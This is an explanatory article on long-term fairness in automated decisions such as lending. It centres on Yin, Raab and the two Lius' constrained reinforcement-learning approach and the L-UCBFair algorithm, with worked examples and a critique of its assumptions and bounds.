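# Mingyan Liu on long-term fairness when population dynamics are unknown

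## How automated decisions change the populations they judge

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), a machine-learning paper, studies how a system that makes decisions about people, such as loan approvals or school admissions, can be fair over time when its decisions change the population in ways nobody knows in advance. Mingyan Liu and coauthors propose that the system can learn how the population responds while it operates, using reinforcement learning (trial and error aimed at reward summed over many steps) with a constraint on cumulative unfairness. Under certain assumptions, they prove limits on how much reward and fairness one such algorithm loses while it learns. In simulations, their algorithms gave up short-term reward to bring about better-qualified populations.

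Tongxin Yin of the University of Michigan and Reilly Raab of the University of California, Santa Cruz, contributed equally as first authors. Their coauthors were Mingyan Liu, also of Michigan, and Yang Liu, of Santa Cruz and ByteDance Research, so the claims are not Mingyan Liu's alone. They posted the paper on 19 April 2023. It was runner-up for best paper at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and they presented the full version in December at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

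Part of the money came from a wider project, "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop". The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it $625,000 and Amazon $375,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins $1M grant for research on fairness*. Yang Liu leads the project, and Mingyan Liu is the principal investigator for Michigan. In the University of Michigan's *Fairer AI for long-term equity* (2021), Mingyan Liu said there is "a lot we need to learn" if researchers want "solutions that achieve equity in the long-term". Yang Liu said at the time that good data on how people respond to a sequence of decisions are usually missing. To collect some, the team planned an online game in which recruits would play loan applicants.

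### A bank and two groups

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. A group's qualification rate is the share of its applicants who would repay, which is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The bank cannot see who would repay, so it relies on a credit score that is informative but imperfect. Say it approves 45 of the 60 repayers and 10 of the 40 defaulters in group A, and 30 of the 40 repayers and 15 of the 60 defaulters in group B.

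This bank satisfies equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups (here 75%). It also satisfies equalized odds, which adds the same requirement for people who would default (25%). But it violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates overall, because it approves 55 people from A and 45 from B. Changing the cutoffs cannot remove this conflict while the qualification rates differ. If a bank approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, and defaulters at the same lower rate in both, it must approve more people from the group with more repayers.

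An auditor checks all three criteria on one fixed population at one moment. None of them directly concerns the gap between 60% and 40%, which can close only if the applicants themselves change.

Lending changes applicants. A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score, and a default lowers it. An approved borrower may start a business or stop worrying about qualifying, while a rejected applicant may give up or try harder. Next month's applicants differ from this month's partly because of this month's cutoffs. A bank with a myopic policy then resets its cutoffs to earn the most from the new applicants, ignoring how they will respond. If it gains 1 unit on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default, and faces no fairness constraint, it approves anyone whose probability of repayment exceeds 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. The new cutoffs change people again, which creates a feedback loop.

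### Harm after a single round

Lydia Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed the loop through one turn. In their model an applicant with score x repays with probability ρ(x), and a loan changes that person's score, on average, by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ the (negative) change from defaulting. Adding up Δ(x) over everyone who gets a loan, and dividing by the size of the group, gives the change in the group's mean score. The authors speak of active harm when this change is negative, and of relative harm when it is lower than an unconstrained, profit-maximising bank would have produced.

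Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 100. In a disadvantaged group, 20% of people repay with probability 90%, another 20% with probability 75%, and the remaining 60% with probability 50%. Their expected changes from a loan are +35, +12.5 and −25 points. The bank with the 80% cutoff lends only to the safest fifth, and the group's mean score rises by 7 points. Under demographic parity, if the common approval rate is 40%, the mean rises by 9.5 points, so the constraint has helped. At 60% the mean rises by only 4.5 points, which is relative harm, and at 80% it falls by half a point. The common rate depends on the other group. If that group has many good customers, the bank would rather lend widely in both groups than turn those customers away.

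Lydia Liu and colleagues prove that the same constraint can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, whether it is demographic parity or equal opportunity. In some settings, demographic parity causes a decline and equal opportunity does not. An unconstrained bank never causes a decline under what they call a mild assumption, which is in effect that as the chance of repayment falls, loans become unprofitable for the bank before they start to hurt the borrower. This holds in the example, where the bank needs an 80% chance of repayment and the borrower breaks even at 67%, but it would fail for a lender that earns most of its money from late fees.

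Two of the model's assumptions are somewhat doubtful. The first is that rejection does not harm applicants on average, which favours cautious lending, though the authors show how to include such harm. The second is that the bank knows everyone's repayment probability. If it underestimates that probability for the disadvantaged group, fairness criteria do harm in fewer cases, because some of the extra loans go to people who should have had them anyway. The basic finding has lasted despite these doubts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) still treats as central to the field the idea that imposing fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even hurt the disadvantaged group.

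### Who stays, and who becomes qualified

Over many rounds people can also leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, a paper that Mingyan Liu co-authored, modelled the number of users in a group as

N(t+1) = N(t)·π(t) + β,

with π(t) the fraction who stay and β the number of newcomers. A group with 100 newcomers a round and 90% retention levels off at 1,000 users; with 80% retention it levels off at 500. Suppose the system is speech recognition and people leave when it misunderstands them. The smaller group then counts for less when the developer retrains the system, its error rate goes up, and more of its members leave. The authors prove that, under a condition capturing this spiral, a shift in the groups' relative sizes continues in the direction in which it began. Fairness constraints do not stop it if they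 equalize the wrong thing. Equal acceptance rates are no help to people who leave because of errors. A designer who knows why users leave can choose a criterion that fits, but has to know that first.

In 2020 Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, kept everyone in the pool and asked where the qualification rate itself ends up. Mingyan Liu and Yang Liu were both co-authors. Each group has four fixed probabilities of being qualified in the next round: for people now qualified and accepted, qualified and rejected, unqualified and accepted, and unqualified and rejected. Averaging over the bank's decisions leaves two numbers, g₁, the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and g₀, the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. If α(t) is the group's qualification rate in round t, the update rule is

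α(t+1) = g₁·α(t) + g₀·(1 − α(t)).

If g₁ = 0.8 and g₀ = 0.3, a group that starts at 40% qualified moves to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 50%, then to 55%, then to 57.5%. It levels off when as many people lose their qualification as gain it. At that point 0.2α = 0.3(1 − α), so α = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. A group that starts at 90% qualified falls to the same 60%.

The bank's policy affects the rate through g₁ and g₀. Suppose acceptance helps people, so that the qualified stay qualified with probability 0.9 if accepted and 0.6 if rejected, and the unqualified become qualified with probability 0.5 if accepted and 0.2 if rejected. A bank that accepts two thirds of the qualified and one third of the unqualified produces the 0.8 and 0.3 above. If it lowers its cutoff to accept all of the qualified and two thirds of the unqualified, then g₁ = 0.9 and g₀ = 0.4, and the rate settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) =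 80%.

But people might respond the other way, with those accepted making less effort and those rejected making more. If we swap the probabilities, acceptance goes with 0.6 and 0.2 and rejection with 0.9 and 0.5. The stricter policy then leads to an equilibrium of 57% and the looser one to 43%. Zhang and colleagues call the first response the "leg-up" effect and this one the "lack of motivation" effect.

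The calculation is harder in their full model because a myopic bank refits its cutoffs every round, so g₁ and g₀ change with the qualification rates of both groups. The authors prove that at least one equilibrium exists if all the response probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the cutoffs vary continuously with the rates. The equilibrium is unique if some further conditions hold, as they do when acceptance and rejection have nearly the same effect on people. Even with a unique equilibrium, the rates may oscillate and never settle.

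What a fairness constraint does to the gap between the groups depends on where the gap comes from:

- If qualified people have the same scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, but the groups respond differently to decisions, then demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the gap (or at worst leave it alone) when the leg-up effect dominates. When lack of motivation dominates they widen it or leave it alone.
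- If the groups respond identically but the unqualified members of one group tend to have lower scores, the results cover only the leg-up case, with the profit on a good loan large enough relative to the loss on a bad one. Equal opportunity then narrows the gap. Demographic parity either narrows it or reverses which group is behind.
- If the groups would have reached equality with no constraint at all, either constraint upsets that equality whenever equally qualified people have different score distributions in the two groups.

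The first result holds for the reason shown in the worked example. A constraint makes the bank accept more people from the group that is behind and fewer from the group that is ahead. Whether each group then improves or declines depends on whether acceptance helps people or discourages them.

The 2020 paper also considers policies that are not myopic. Where the leg-up effect dominates, a bank can raise the long-run qualification rate of both groups by keeping to the fairness constraint but setting cutoffs below those that maximize immediate profit. The bank loses profit now, though not necessarily in total. Yin and colleagues later wanted an algorithm to learn a very similar policy, but in the 2020 work the person setting the cutoffs had to know already which effect dominated.

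### The reviewers' doubts

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), one reviewer criticized the Markov assumption, under which the next state depends only on the present state and decision. The reviewer pointed out that banks look at an applicant's entire history, including earlier rejections. The authors replied that the assumption holds if the state includes a sufficient summary of the past, and that lenders do use such summaries in practice, especially credit scores.

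That reply works well for the bank but less well for the applicants. A credit score may contain everything the bank uses, but a person whom banks have rejected five times may well react differently from someone with the same score and a first rejection, and the four probabilities are meant to describe that reaction. Another reviewer noted that people may also respond to how their whole group fares, not only to their own result. The authors answered that their update rule is not linear in the qualification rate, since the bank's cutoffs depend on that rate. This is true, but the response probabilities stay fixed, so the model still leaves out these reactions.

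Reviewers also objected to an experiment with data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict re-offending. The authors had assumed that prison makes re-offending less likely, but there is evidence for the opposite. They reran the simulation under all four combinations of responses. In the published results, with no fairness constraint, the re-offending rate oscillated in 29% of the settings in which prison reduced re-offending and in none of the settings in which prison increased it. Reviewers also complained that a lender learns who repays only among the people it lends to. The authors set this aside as a separate problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has since addressed it and proves that naive ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper with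 two reviewers in favour and one scoring it just below the threshold.

### Gaps between groups that behave identically

In the 2020 model, a lasting gap without any constraint typically reflects a built-in difference between the groups, either in their scores or in their responses. *Unintended Selection* (2021), by Raab and Yang Liu, removes both differences. Its groups differ only in size and initial qualification rate. People copy strategies that seem to succeed within their own group, following the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, and the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone.

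The gap persists anyway. The bank's cutoff depends only on the average qualification rate of the whole population, and the cutoff alone determines whether people are better off qualified or unqualified. Once the average reaches the value at which they are equally well off either way, nobody has a reason to change. If that value is 60% and the groups are of equal size, the rates can settle at 80% and 40% just as they can at 60% and 60%. The bank satisfies equalized odds throughout because it uses one cutoff and equally qualified people have the same scores in both groups.

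Demographic parity did no better in their simulation. Under it, the bank kept approving many unqualified members of the less-qualified group, who then had little reason to become qualified. Small group-specific adjustments to the cutoff, proportional to the current gaps, closed those gaps but slightly violated equalized odds. Raab and Liu consider the complete isolation of the groups their most tenuous assumption and conjecture that even weak imitation across groups would bring equality in the default setting. If they are right, the result applies more to closed communities than to categories such as race or sex, whose members mix.

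### What the analyst had to know

In all of these results, the analyst specifies the response rule in advance: the effect of a loan on a score, the retention rate, the four probabilities, or the habit of imitation. Zhang and colleagues concede that their probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. Their experiments used real credit data but simulated the responses because nothing better was available. The decision-maker is also nearly always myopic. Raab and Liu's adjustable cutoffs are a partial exception, though they derived the adjustment from the known model.

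Yin and colleagues doubt that such knowledge is available, since even a sound theory of human behaviour leaves people's preferences and attitudes to risk uncertain. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey that appeared a year after their preprint, still listed unknown dynamics among the field's largely unexplored problems. Wen and colleagues had tried to learn the response instead of assuming it in 2019, when they applied reinforcement learning to long-term fairness. Their method explored first and then committed to a policy. It also worked only with finite sets of states and actions, whereas a qualification rate or a credit cutoff can take any value in a range.

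## Long-term fairness defined as a constrained learning problem

Yin and colleagues build up the problem from a single round of decisions. Each applicant has features X (such as a credit score), a label Y (would repay or would default) and a group G. The joint distribution of the three, s, is a full statistical description of the applicants. The bank picks a classifier a, a rule for predicting Y from X and G, and incurs a loss L(s, a) between 0 and 1. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the bank in the earlier example has a loss of 0.25, because it turned away 25 repayers and approved 25 defaulters among 200 applicants.

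The next stage is static fairness. The bank still minimizes its loss, but only among classifiers whose disparity D(s, a) is at most a cap c. The paper's example of D is the squared gap between the groups' approval rates. The bank approved 55% of one group and 45% of the other, so its disparity is 0.10², or 0.01. A cap of 0.0025 would require the two rates to be within five percentage points of each other.

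Then the population reacts. If s(t) is the distribution in round t and a(t) is the classifier the bank uses, the next distribution s(t+1) is a random draw from P(s(t), a(t)). P, known as the kernel, describes the population dynamics, and the bank does not know it at the start.

### From single rounds to totals

Reinforcement learning deals with this kind of problem. An agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and it looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a large total reward. Here the state is the distribution s(t) and the action is the classifier a(t). With one credit score and two groups, an action is a pair of cutoffs. The bank uses the policy π to choose a classifier for a given population, then uses that classifier to decide which applicants get loans.

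Each step yields a reward r = 1 − L and a fairness utility g = 1 − D (unrelated to the g₁ and g₀ of the 2020 model). Over a horizon of H steps, their expected totals are

V_r(π) = E[r(s(1), a(1)) + … + r(s(H), a(H))]

V_g(π) = E[g(s(1), a(1)) + … + g(s(H), a(H))]

There is no discounting, so the last month counts as much as the first. Long-term fairness is then the problem

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_g(π) ≥ c̃.

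Because g is 1 minus the disparity, the constraint limits the total expected disparity over the whole run to H − c̃. With H = 150 and c̃ = 144, the limit is 6.

The bank has no simulator and must learn P by lending to real people, so there is no general guarantee that it will stay within its budget. Suppose disparity is the gap in qualification rates. Approving more applicants from the group that is behind narrows the gap if the leg-up effect dominates but widens it if the lack of motivation effect does, and the bank doesn't know at first which one dominates. When the budget is tight, no first lending decision keeps the bank within it in both cases, and the bank can only find out which case it is in by making one.

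So the authors measure how far a policy falls short. If π* is the best policy that satisfies the constraint,

Regret(π) = V_r(π*) − V_r(π)

Distortion(π) = max[0, c̃ − V_g(π)].

If the best fair policy, π*, would earn 100 and the bank earns 92, the bank's regret is 8. If its fairness utility is 141 and the requirement is 144, its distortion is 3. If its fairness utility is 148, its distortion is zero, because only shortfalls count. A bank that ignores fairness may well earn more than π* and have negative regret, so low regret is a good result only if distortion is also low. The paper's theorem bounds both regret and distortion.

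*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* places this work among methods that need either known dynamics or the freedom to explore at random while learning. This work relies on exploration, and applicants bear part of the burden, because the bank refuses some of them or gives them loans they can't afford partly to see what happens.

### One applicant or a whole population

In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) use a state that describes a single applicant. In their loan example, the state is two numbers, roughly the applicant's counts of past repayments and past defaults. A refusal can also raise the default count slightly, because a rejected person may turn to more expensive credit. Their version of demographic parity requires that the two groups receive loans equally often on average over time, with later loans counting for less. If there are finitely many states and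 actions and the dynamics are known, linear programming finds the best fair policy exactly.

Yin and colleagues describe this approach as tabular, meaning that it needs an entry for every pair of state and action. If a bank describes its population only by two qualification rates, rounded to whole percentages, and rounds its two cutoffs just as coarsely, the table has about 104 million entries. But only the algorithm with an exact guarantee requires finite lists of states and actions. Wen and colleagues also offer an algorithm without this restriction. It repeatedly samples many policies and keeps the better ones, but it may settle on a policy that is only locally best.

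Treating the whole population distribution as the state also lets people's responses depend on how the rest of their group is doing, as they do if people copy successful peers. In the loan example of Wen and colleagues, what happens to applicants depends only on their own record and the bank's decision. But P has to work the same way every month, so the model doesn't cover recessions, and it keeps the Markov assumption of the 2020 paper. Yin and colleagues accept both limits for simplicity and tractability.

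In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty for earlier fairness models in general. In their lending simulator, people whom the bank keeps refusing gradually stop applying. A modeller could add willingness to apply to the state, but the lender does not observe it, and a group that has stopped applying supplies no data. For Yin and colleagues, this is more a problem with the assumption that the bank sees the whole state than with the kernel, which could include such behaviour.

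### Equal qualification as a goal

Qualification-rate parity is useless as a constraint in a single round. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, the disparity is 0.04 whichever classifier the bank picks, so a cap on the disparity rules out either every classifier or none. Parity becomes a usable goal only when a policy can anticipate how the population will change.

The leg-up example from the 2020 model shows how. The looser cutoff raises a group from 40% qualified to 60% in one month, while the stricter one keeps a group at 60%. Suppose the bank applies the looser cutoff to B and the stricter one to A for a month, then the looser one to both groups. The gap closes after the first month, both groups climb towards 80%, and total disparity over the run is 0.04.

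A myopic bank choosing between these two cutoffs would start with the stricter one, which misjudges a third of group B every month, because the looser one misjudges 40% in the first month. The looser cutoff's error then falls to 27% and 20% as more people become qualified. The plan also breaks demographic parity in its first month, when the bank approves 80% of B and 53% of A. A regulator who enforced equal approval rates every month would rule it out.

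Other researchers have begun to define fairness by the condition of the population. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) limits the difference between the groups' mean scores. Palit and colleagues compared a penalty on the wealth gap between men and women with a penalty on unequal approval of creditworthy applicants. Under the wealth penalty, the gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan at some point, and the bank earned two thirds of the maximum profit. Under the approval penalty, 15 to 26% of each group never received a loan. Their simulator favours generous lending, though, because a borrower who defaults loses no wealth.

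Qualification-rate parity has its own weakness, because it does not depend on how high the rates are. Groups at 10% and 10% satisfy it as well as groups at 80% and 80%. The loss function determines which of these the bank steers towards, and even a reasonable-looking one can favour the worse outcome. If the loss is the share of wrong decisions, a population in which nobody would repay is ideal, since the bank can reject everyone, make no mistakes and have perfect parity. In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the share of the population that is both qualified and approved.

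The goal may also be impossible to meet. The paper assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, which is called Slater's condition. This assumption is safe for demographic parity, because a bank that approves everybody has no disparity. But no policy is guaranteed to equalize qualification rates. If nothing the bank does affects a 20-point gap, that gap adds 0.04 a month to the measured unfairness, or 6 over 150 months, and no policy can meet a limit below that. Similarly, Wen and colleagues prove that under their own definition, a fair policy always exists if people's outcomes depend only on the decision, but may not exist if outcomes also depend on a person's state.

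A simulation of school admissions in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Giovani Valdrighi and two coauthors, came close to this situation. The target was a gap of at most 5 points between the groups' exam pass rates. An algorithm with no fairness aim left an average gap of 15 points, and one with a fairness aim and access to every student's result still left 12. The students' starting position and the built-in dynamics affected the gap more than the school's choice of students did.

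### Two histories with the same total

Suppose a bank's approval rate for one group is 20 points below its rate for the other every month. The disparity is 0.2² = 0.04 each month, which adds up to 6 over 150 months. Another bank approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other for six months, then keeps the rates equal for the other 144. Its disparity is 1 for six months and 0 afterwards, which also adds up to 6. Since V_g is an expected value, a third bank could reach the same total by choosing at random each month, with a 4% chance of approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and equal rates otherwise. The paper's experiments halve every disparity, so each total would be 3.

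Squaring already makes large gaps count for more. If D were the plain gap, the steady history would total 30 and match 30 months of exclusion instead of six. But Yin and colleagues offer the square as an example and do not argue for it, and choosing a different exponent would not settle whether these histories are equally fair. Total exclusion seems worse for people who needed a loan in those six months, and equal rates in month 100 don't help them. The steady gap never ends, so it affects everyone in the group who ever applies. The exclusion may also leave the group less qualified for years, and under demographic parity that damage adds nothing to the total if later approval rates are equal.

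The constraint also gives the bank no incentive to make amends, because a squared gap is never negative and favouring the excluded group afterwards would only add to the disparity. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) compares rules based only on the current allocation with "perfect-recall" rules, which use later allocations to offset earlier ones, and with a compromise in which old imbalances gradually lose weight. Wen and colleagues' definition also permits offsetting, because it compares averages over time. Offsetting is easier to defend when the people who lost out are still there to benefit.

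Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, criticize the summed gaps. In their example, a bank receives one application from the blue group and 100 from the red group in the first month, and refuses them all. In the second month it receives 100 from blue and one from red, and approves them all. The gap is zero in both months, so the total disparity is zero, yet the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones. If the single red approval had come in the first month, the overall rates would be the same but the total disparity would be about 1. Xu and colleagues propose dividing each group's total approvals by its total applications over the whole period.

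The example requires applicant numbers to swing sharply between months, which could happen at a real bank but not in the simulations of Yin and colleagues, where group sizes are constant. If the bank's own refusals drove the red group away, the bank can't be defended on the grounds that it treated everyone alike in each month and that the red applicants were unlucky in their timing. A theory of long-term fairness should count such effects. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, which Yang Liu coauthored, repeats the objection and calls for more work on the tension between fairness at each step and fairness overall.

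*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) uses a criterion called qualification gain parity, which requires a policy to give both groups the same expected total gain in qualification. Gains add up from step to step, so the total depends only on people's starting and final qualifications. Under this criterion, six months of exclusion matter only if they leave people less qualified at the end.

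The basic version also does not correct the initial gap. Groups that rise from 60% and 40% to 70% and 50% have gained equally. Lear and Zhang therefore add an extension with an imaginary earlier period, in which both groups start from the same distribution. If we measure gains in percentage points, the group that is ahead has already gained 20 points more than the other before the bank acts, so parity requires the other group to catch up. This comes close to requiring equal qualification rates at the end of the run. The sum that Yin and colleagues use also penalizes a bank pursuing qualification-rate parity for the gap in every earlier month.

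### What a lender never finds out

All of these calculations assume that the bank sees the full state, including who would repay. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the bank must estimate the state from a sample, and they point out that the resulting errors vanish as the sample grows. This is true of sampling error, but if the bank keeps rejecting the same kinds of people, more applicants will not solve the problem that reviewers raised about the 2020 paper, which is that the outcomes of rejected people are missing.

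Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay and 40 of 100 in group B. The bank approves 48 repayers and 12 defaulters from A, and 16 repayers and 4 defaulters from B. In both groups, 80% of the approved applicants repay, so the groups look equally qualified. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among repayers, and if the bank measures it on approved applicants alone, the rate is 100% in both groups. In fact the bank approved 80% of the repayers in A and 40% of those in B. Valdrighi and colleagues prove in general that parity among accepted people does not imply parity in the whole population, and that the equal opportunity gap measured on accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap.

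The bank could use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the model's errors can hide the gap as well. In the example, 30% of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. If the model correctly predicts 30% for A but predicts 55% for B, B appears to have 16 + 0.55 × 80 = 60 repayers, the same as A. The size of the mistake is the rejection rate times the prediction error, here 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 points. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore train their algorithm to keep this product small, partly by approving more applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain.

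They tested it in a simulated lending market where a repaid loan raises a credit score by one point, a default lowers it by one and a rejection leaves it unchanged. Three existing fairness methods, including the one by Xu and colleagues, measured equal opportunity using only the outcomes of accepted applicants. These methods left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, no better overall than the 0.38 left by an algorithm with no fairness aim. The new method reduced the gap to 0.03 but earned much less. From a starting balance of 1,000, it finished with 1,246, while the three existing methods finished with about 1,630.

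Valdrighi and colleagues did not test either of Yin and colleagues' algorithms, L-UCBFair, which has proven bounds, and R-TD3, the deep-learning alternative. How much either would be hindered by missing repayment data on rejected applicants depends on the choice of reward and disparity. A lender knows its approval rates, so it can measure demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid. If its reward is the share of applicants who are both approved and qualified, it can count those too. It cannot measure qualification-rate parity this way. Even with demographic parity, the policy takes the population's qualification rates as an input, so the lender would have to estimate them for the people it turned away.

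## The L-UCBFair algorithm and what its guarantee promises

L-UCBFair assumes that the population's full state is known and does not address the problem of missing outcomes. It divides time into K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode, the bank fixes a plan for each of the next H months and each state the population might be in. It revises the plan only after the episode ends.

Most of L-UCBFair comes from two earlier papers. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed how to estimate future reward and encourage exploration. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, added a constraint. Both methods need a finite list of actions. Yin and colleagues extend them to continuous actions such as credit cutoffs.

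### One episode

The bank first uses its past data to estimate the reward and fairness utility that each possible decision would bring by the end of the episode. It works backwards from the last month, because the value of a decision in month 5 depends on what the bank can do from month 6 onwards. Suppose the bank used certain cutoffs in month 5 of an earlier episode, earned 0.4, and reached a population from which it now expects to earn 62 more. That gives one data point, 62.4. The bank fits a linear formula w·φ(s, a) to all such points by least squares, where φ(s, a) is a list of d numbers, or features, describing the population s and the cutoffs a. The method is called model-free because it never estimates the kernel P.

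L-UCBFair then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. Jin and colleagues explain the bonus as β/√m, where m is in effect the number of times the bank has tried similar decisions. If β = 10, a pair of cutoffs with m = 25 gets a bonus of 2, and a pair with m = 400 gets 0.5. If their estimates are 60 and 61, the bonuses raise them to 62 and 61.5, so the bank tries the first, less familiar pair and learns more about it. L-UCBFair caps every estimate at H, the largest possible total.

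The bank scores each decision by Q_r + νQ_g, where Q_r and Q_g are its estimates of future reward and future fairness. The multiplier ν sets how much fairness counts relative to reward. Because there are infinitely many possible cutoffs, L-UCBFair picks M centres and divides the action space into M regions, each containing the points nearest to one centre. It scores only the centres and chooses a region at random, with probability proportional to exp(α(Q_r + νQ_g)). This is a softmax rule with α large enough that the highest-scoring regions get nearly all the probability. The bank then draws its cutoffs uniformly from the chosen region.

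The softmax comes from Ghosh and colleagues. The proof requires the estimates to change smoothly, but if the bank always chose the decision with the highest score, a tiny change in the data could switch it from a profitable, unfair decision to an unprofitable, fair one with almost the same score.

Between episodes the bank updates the multiplier:

ν ← ν + η(c̃ − V̂_g), kept between 0 and a cap ν_max.

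Here V̂_g is the estimated fairness utility of the plan. If the requirement c̃ is 144, the estimate is 141 and η is 0.1, then ν rises by 0.3 and fairness gets more weight in the next episode. If the estimate exceeds the requirement, ν falls.

A drawback of L-UCBFair is that it adds the exploration bonus to its fairness estimates too, so it scores an untried decision as fair until the data show otherwise. Fairness has no weight at first because ν starts at zero and these estimates start near their maximum.

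### What the proof assumes

- **Slater's condition.** In symbols, some policy π̄ has V_g(π̄) ≥ c̃ + γ, where γ > 0 is the margin.
- **A linear MDP.** Reward, fairness and transitions are all linear in the known features: r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_r, g(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ_g and P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′). The bank does not know θ_r, θ_g or μ.
- **Smooth features.** Similar cutoffs have similar features: ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖ ≤ ρ‖a − a′‖.
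- **A bounded multiplier.** The ideal multiplier ν* is at most ν_max = H/γ. This follows from Slater's condition, but the bank has to know γ, or a lower limit for it, to set the cap. If H = 150 and some policy beats the requirement by 3, the cap is 50.

Linearity is by far the most demanding of these. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the features are non-negative and sum to 1, so the next state is drawn from a mixture of d fixed distributions, and the decision affects only the mixture's weights. Yin and colleagues use a neural network that produces 64 features of this kind.

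In the simulations, however, the current qualification rates and the cutoffs fully determine the next rates. A mixture can produce one certain outcome only if every distribution with nonzero weight produces that outcome. With 64 features, there could be at most 64 different next populations, but the simulated rates vary continuously. So the mixture assumption can't hold exactly even in the paper's own experiments.

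Yin and colleagues say only that their features approximately satisfy the linearity assumption. They add that linearity is well justified in continuous time if one allows infinitely many features. Jin and colleagues studied approximate linearity for their own algorithm. If the true transition probabilities are within ζ of linear ones, regret grows by an extra term of order ζdH²K. With d = 64 and H = 100, this term exceeds HK, the largest possible regret, unless ζ is below about 1/6,400. In practice, it may be enough for future totals to be roughly linear in the features, a weaker requirement, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

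### The theorem and its proof

Over K episodes, with sₖ the population at the start of episode k and πₖ the plan for it, the paper defines

Regret(K) = Σₖ [V_r(π*, sₖ) − V_r(πₖ, sₖ)]

Distortion(K) = max[0, Σₖ (c̃ − V_g(πₖ, sₖ))].

Theorem 3.3 states that, with probability 1 − p and suitable settings,

Regret(K) ≤ (bζ′H²√(d³) + (ν_max + 1)H)·√K

Distortion(K) ≤ bζ′·((1 + ν_max)/ν_max)·H²√(d³)·√K,

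where b is a constant and ζ′ = log(4dHK·log(M)/p). Apart from logarithms, both are of order H²√(d³K). The average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues had proved the same order for regret with no constraint and finitely many actions.

The proof bounds Regret + ν·Distortion by a sum of three terms:

1. T₁ is the amount by which the best fair policy's true score exceeds the estimated score of the bank's plan. Because of the bonuses, this can be positive only through the small errors that the softmax and the regions introduce.
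2. T₂ is the amount by which the estimates exceed what the plan really delivers. It is at most about the sum of the bonuses, which shrink as data accumulate, and it supplies the H²√(d³K).
3. T₃ is the cost of adjusting ν gradually, at most ν_max·H√K.

Setting ν = 0 gives the regret bound. Bounding distortion requires another step, because negative regret might offset a large distortion in the sum. Breaking the constraint by x can raise reward by at most ν*x. If ν_max is at least 2ν*, the penalty ν_max·x is at least twice that gain, so a small sum implies a small x. The paper defines the cap ν_max as H/γ but uses 2H/γ here, a slip that affects only constants.

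### How many episodes it takes

Yin and colleagues do not put numbers into the bound. Any learner's regret is at most HK, so the bound is useful only when H²√(d³K) is less than HK. With constants and logarithms set to 1, this requires K > H²d³. For H = 100 and d = 64, that is about 2.6 billion episodes, or 22 billion years if each step is a month. The experiments ran for 2,000 training iterations. Even a bank with four features and one-year episodes of 12 monthly steps would need 9,216 years.

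The theorem sets the bonus parameter β to about dH, so the estimate stays at its cap until the bank has tried similar decisions about d² = 4,096 times. For roughly the first 4,000 episodes, every region would have the same score, and the bank would choose among them at random. L-UCBFair improved well before that in simulation, so the authors presumably used a smaller bonus.

The number of regions the theorem requires is a problem for computation. Every action must lie within 1/(2ρ(1 + ν_max)KH√d) of its region's centre. If ρ = 1, γ = 10 and K = 2,000, with H and d as before, this distance is about 0.00000003, and covering the square of possible values for two cutoffs takes about 620 trillion regions. Ten times as many episodes would require 100 times as many regions, or 10,000 times as many with four cutoffs. The number of regions, M, barely affects the regret bound, where it appears only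 as the logarithm of a logarithm, but the algorithm has to score every region at every step. The experiments ran on a single graphics card, so their regions must have been far coarser.

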